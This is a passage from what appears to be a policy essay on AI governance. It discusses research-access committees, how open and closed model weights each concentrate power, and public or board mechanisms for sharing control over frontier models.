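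Vetting every application in depth would be impractical. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for its credits. A committee that spent two hours on each of 2,000 applications a month would need about 27 full-time reviewers. The committee could instead approve ordinary prompting almost automatically, check identity and security before allowing fine-tuning, and save full reviews for requests to access the internals, which far fewer people would make.

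The committee would also need rules for rejecting researchers, and should give reasons and allow an appeal, unlike Anthropic's present programme. It would need rules for developers that refuse its requests too, although a voluntary body can only publish the refusal. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Harrington and Vermeulen offer as a model, covers refusals by large online platforms. Under Article 40, a national regulator approves the researcher and asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

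A similar law for AI models would remove much of the developer's control over which questions researchers can study. The existing law covers platforms' data and was not written to give access to a model's internals. It may cover AI products that a large platform has built into its services, and two research groups have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant.

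### Concentration of power

Better research access would still leave the developer in charge of the model. If only a few companies hold the weights of the best models, they and their governments decide who can use those models, at what price and for what purposes. In June 2026, one US government department caused users worldwide to lose access to Fable 5 for 18 days. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya that had built a service on the model had no say in the decision and no copy of the model to use instead.

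The gap between insiders and everyone else may also grow. *Model access for third-parties* estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind companies' best internal models, and argues that this delay matters more as progress speeds up. In a scenario the post takes from a forecasting model, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast for insiders in June 2028, and perhaps twice as fast for outsiders who are three months behind. By February 2029, it is 84 times as fast for insiders and 9 times as fast for outsiders. This is speculative, and the post warns that its numbers probably exaggerate the gap. Open weights would not close the gap, because companies that publish their models can still use them internally first.

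The usual reply is that open weights spread power less than they seem to, because running a large model takes money and skill. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the cost of the chips alone needed to run two large open models from early 2025.

| Model | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8 Nvidia H100s | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B at full precision, with the longest inputs | 12 Nvidia H100s | $300,000 |
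| DeepSeek v3 | 8 Nvidia H200s | $256,000 |

Institutions that run open models must pay for servers, electricity and staff, so use of the largest open models is concentrated among fewer institutions than use of closed models. Dong and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all institutions use a type of model equally and 1 if a single institution accounts for all the use. In 2026, open models with more than 70 billion weights scored 0.90 and closed models about 0.82. Researchers in richer countries also used open models more, while use of closed models had little connection with a country's wealth, probably because researchers don't need their own hardware to use an API. A poorly funded university may therefore benefit more from a cheap API than from free weights that it can't afford to run.

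This reply weakens the case for open weights but does not defeat it. Five universities sharing DeepSeek's eight chips for three years would each pay about $17,000 a year, and a government could easily afford its own. People who cannot run a model themselves can choose among companies that host it, so no single supplier can cut them off. But they would still depend on the few companies that make advanced chips and the governments that control chip exports.

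### Sharing decisions instead of weights

Seger and colleagues proposed public deliberation and democratic structures inside companies as other ways to distribute control. Both have been tried, but neither has given the public dependable power over a frontier model.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The public had some influence, but Anthropic chose the question and could ignore the answers. The exercise was also about how a model should behave, a less threatening subject for a company than whether to release it.

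Deliberation can lead to binding decisions when an institution with authority acts on its results. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended relaxing the country's ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and voters changed the constitution the next year. A comparable process for AI would need a legislature or regulator to agree beforehand to act on the result or explain publicly why it would not. The process would be too slow for most individual releases, so it would better suit general rules, such as how much risk is acceptable or who should get early access.

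Board seats come closer to direct control, but a board's legal authority may not be enough if staff and a major partner oppose its decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied much of the company's money and computing, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

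Later arrangements give outsiders formal powers too. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect most of the board. These powers are useful checks on the pursuit of profit, but they are not democratic, because the public chooses none of the people who hold them and the trustees choose their own successors. People outside the United States, who make up most users, have no more say than before.

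Governments are the only outsiders that have clearly forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model, and each acts for its own citizens. A country that wants protection from another government's decisions could negotiate to keep a copy of the weights on its own secure servers, with limits on how it may use them. The copy would keep essential services running if the supplier withdrew the model. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and the developer's government would have to approve the deal. Close allies and rich customers would probably get such terms first, and the countries with the least influence over AI would have the most trouble getting them.
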